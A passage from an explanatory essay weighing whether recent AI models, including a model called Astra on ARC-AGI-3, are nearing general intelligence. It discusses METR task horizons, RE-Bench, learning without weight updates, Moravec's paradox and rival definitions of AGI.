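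If a model made fatal mistakes at a constant rate, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.5 that would be 93 minutes, far more than the measured 27. Slips that build up over time, the simplest explanation of the Tower of Hanoi results, therefore can't fully explain its failures. Some short tasks must have been hard for it, and some long ones easy.

METR had few long tasks, so its estimates have wide margins. Its 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from under two hours to more than 20, and the problem is worse for newer models, which have longer horizons. Most of METR's tasks also have answers that a program can check. In August 2025, METR tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from real software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of the passing code that METR reviewed was usable without further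 work, because of problems such as missing tests and poor style.

Research tests support the same conclusion, although the clearest ones used models that are now old. METR's RE-Bench (2024) gave AI agents and human experts the same machine-learning engineering problems. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, they scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents gained less from additional time than the experts did, the opposite of what one would hope for from a system whose strength is long deliberation.

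In 2025, Chenglei Si and colleagues had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out a research idea that came from either an expert or a language model. Reviewers in an earlier study had found the model's ideas more novel. After the ideas were carried out, ratings of the model's ideas fell much further than ratings of the experts' ideas, and the model's ideas lost their advantage. Judging in advance which idea will matter is another case of Fodor's relevance problem, and no checker can settle it in time to be useful for training.

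Since then, models have solved open problems in mathematics, including, according to OpenAI, the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing question about networks. Mathematics is unusual in that people can recognize a good result once they have a proof. These successes are therefore strong evidence that models can deliberate, but weaker evidence that they can do research in which even the question is unclear.

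### Learning that lasts

Astra learned unfamiliar games quickly. With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says it had expected people to keep an advantage in the number of actions needed even after models could finish the games. The result counts against the claim that language models always need far more experience than people to learn something new.

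However, Astra's parameters did not change while it played. It kept what it learned in its notes and stored reasoning, and it would start the next game without them unless someone carried them over. Transformer points out more generally that developers freeze a model's parameters after training. A new employee also starts out slow, but improves over months in ways that nobody writes down.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made this argument in 2025 with the example of a saxophone lesson. Suppose a student tries to play, fails and leaves, and the next student gets written notes on what went wrong. No notes, however good, would let a student play well on the first try. The example is persuasive for skills like music but less so for office work, much of which consists of following written instructions. Astra's results also show that some kinds of learning can be captured in notes.

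*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, divided human cognitive ability into ten areas, based on a standard theory of intelligence, and scored models on each. GPT-5 scored 57% overall and 0% on storing new long-term memories. Developers have since added ways to save notes between conversations, but these notes are more like a written record than a skill learned through practice.

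Whether Astra is data-efficient depends on whether one counts its training. It needed little experience of each game, but it had already trained on a large share of everything people have written. It also cost much more than the human testers. ARC Prize paid them about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed, while Astra's run at maximum effort with the Standard harness cost $26,098 for 55 games, or about $475 each. ARC Prize defines general AI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra meets that standard on these games when efficiency is measured in actions, but it falls far short when measured in money, and the difference in energy is larger still.

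The skeptics quoted in Transformer are most concerned with training. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs his own company, told Patel in 2025 that the years from 2020 to 2025 were an age of scaling and that the field has returned to an age of research. He also argued that models generalize much worse than people do. He thinks the obstacle is how models learn, which more deliberation after training would not fix.

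### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been perceiving and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined these skills so much that people don't notice how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels hard because humans are not very good at it.

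If he was right, deliberate thought was never likely to be the last obstacle to general AI. It might be among the easier parts of the mind to build, even though psychologists find it the hardest to explain.

Another possible explanation is that developers had more of the right data for reasoning than for handling objects. The internet contains a huge record of people's reasoning and almost none of what a hand feels when it picks up an egg. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objects that nobody has tested the paradox across a fair sample of tasks. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or hard for both, so the tasks they do study will seem to support the paradox.

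Robots have improved, but from a low level. In April 2025, Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never been in, though it often made mistakes. That October, 1X began taking orders for a household robot called NEO, but when a *Wall Street Journal* reporter tried it, a person with a headset was controlling it remotely. Waymo's cars carry passengers in several cities, though Transformer notes that they still sometimes drive in circles for no apparent reason.

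Vision is uneven too. In Liu and Lee's shell-game tests, the best models could find a hidden ball only before the first swap. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test this weakness, because it gives models each grid as text. Its games are also turn-based so that quick reactions don't matter. Astra's 99.9% score is therefore no evidence that Moravec's paradox is fading. If anything, the score is a new example of the paradox, since the model can now plan better than most people in a maze while household robots have trouble loading a dishwasher.

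### What each side means by general AI

Much of the disagreement about obstacles comes from definitions.

| Who | What the goal is | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize | Learning any skill a human can, as efficiently | Open-ended problems and invention |
| OpenAI | Highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work | Longer and more reliable work |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | "Powerful AI", smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, with no body required | Little that scaling won't supply |
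| Yann LeCun | Human-level AI, since he doesn't think human intelligence is general | World models, and planning with them |
| Gary Marcus | Flexible intelligence, as resourceful and reliable as a person's | Symbols and explicit models of the world |
| Melanie Mitchell | No settled definition | Good ways to measure it |

OpenAI's standard for general AI is about work, so a game can't show whether a model meets it. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) noted in late October that OpenAI had published no result for Astra on GDPval, OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations. Most economically valuable work is arguably partly physical, which would make robots matter more to OpenAI's definition than the company's products suggest.

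Amodei's definition doesn't require a body, so it excludes robotics. He also suggested in a 2026 interview with Patel that models might get most of the way to meeting it without learning on the job, because they can hold so much in their context. He sees better deliberation and more training as nearly all that is needed. Ed Chi at Google DeepMind similarly treats System 2 as the next milestone, though he hasn't said it is the last one.

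LeCun still holds that scaling language models won't produce human-level AI. Astra's games have simple rules and few possible moves, so they don't refute that view, but they make one version of it harder to defend. A language model can evidently build a model of an unfamiliar world and plan with it when text can describe that world. It is still unknown whether a language model can do the same for a physical setting such as a kitchen.

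Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-time critic of deep learning, argues that recent systems succeed partly because they use symbolic tools such as code. Zenil agrees. Astra wrote code for tu93, but its 99.9% came from a setup in which ARC Prize gave it no tools. Its notes under the Standard harness were nevertheless full of symbols. In one game it invented a shorthand for lengthening and shortening colored parts in a certain order. Marcus could rightly say that this shows how useful symbols are, and his opponents could rightly say that it shows a network can come up with them unaided. His demand for reliability has held up better. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that the best model on a test of accurate recall scored 54 on a scale from −100 to 100.

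Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks researchers lack adequate ways to measure machine cognition. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI a form of alien intelligence and suggests studying it with methods that psychologists developed for babies and animals. As a warning, she cites Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s by tapping out correct answers with his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that the horse was watching his questioners, who relaxed without knowing it when he reached the right number. Nobody had cheated, but the correct answers reflected Hans's ability to read people rather than an ability to do arithmetic.

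### Improvement without an explanation

The top score on version 3 under a common harness rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months. Whatever its cause, that is a large gain in ability, and Witness and similar checks may reduce it but won't eliminate it. The gain has added much less to the understanding of deliberate thought. Anthropic has not explained why Opus 5 did so much better than its predecessors. ARC Prize attributes the gain to stronger logical reasoning, but that describes the improvement more than it explains it.

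More capable systems can be harder to study. Under the Standard harness, anyone can read the notes that Astra relies on from one move to the next. Under the Provider Adapter, where Astra nearly solved the test, it also relies on stored reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see, so outsiders can learn less about how it achieved that result.
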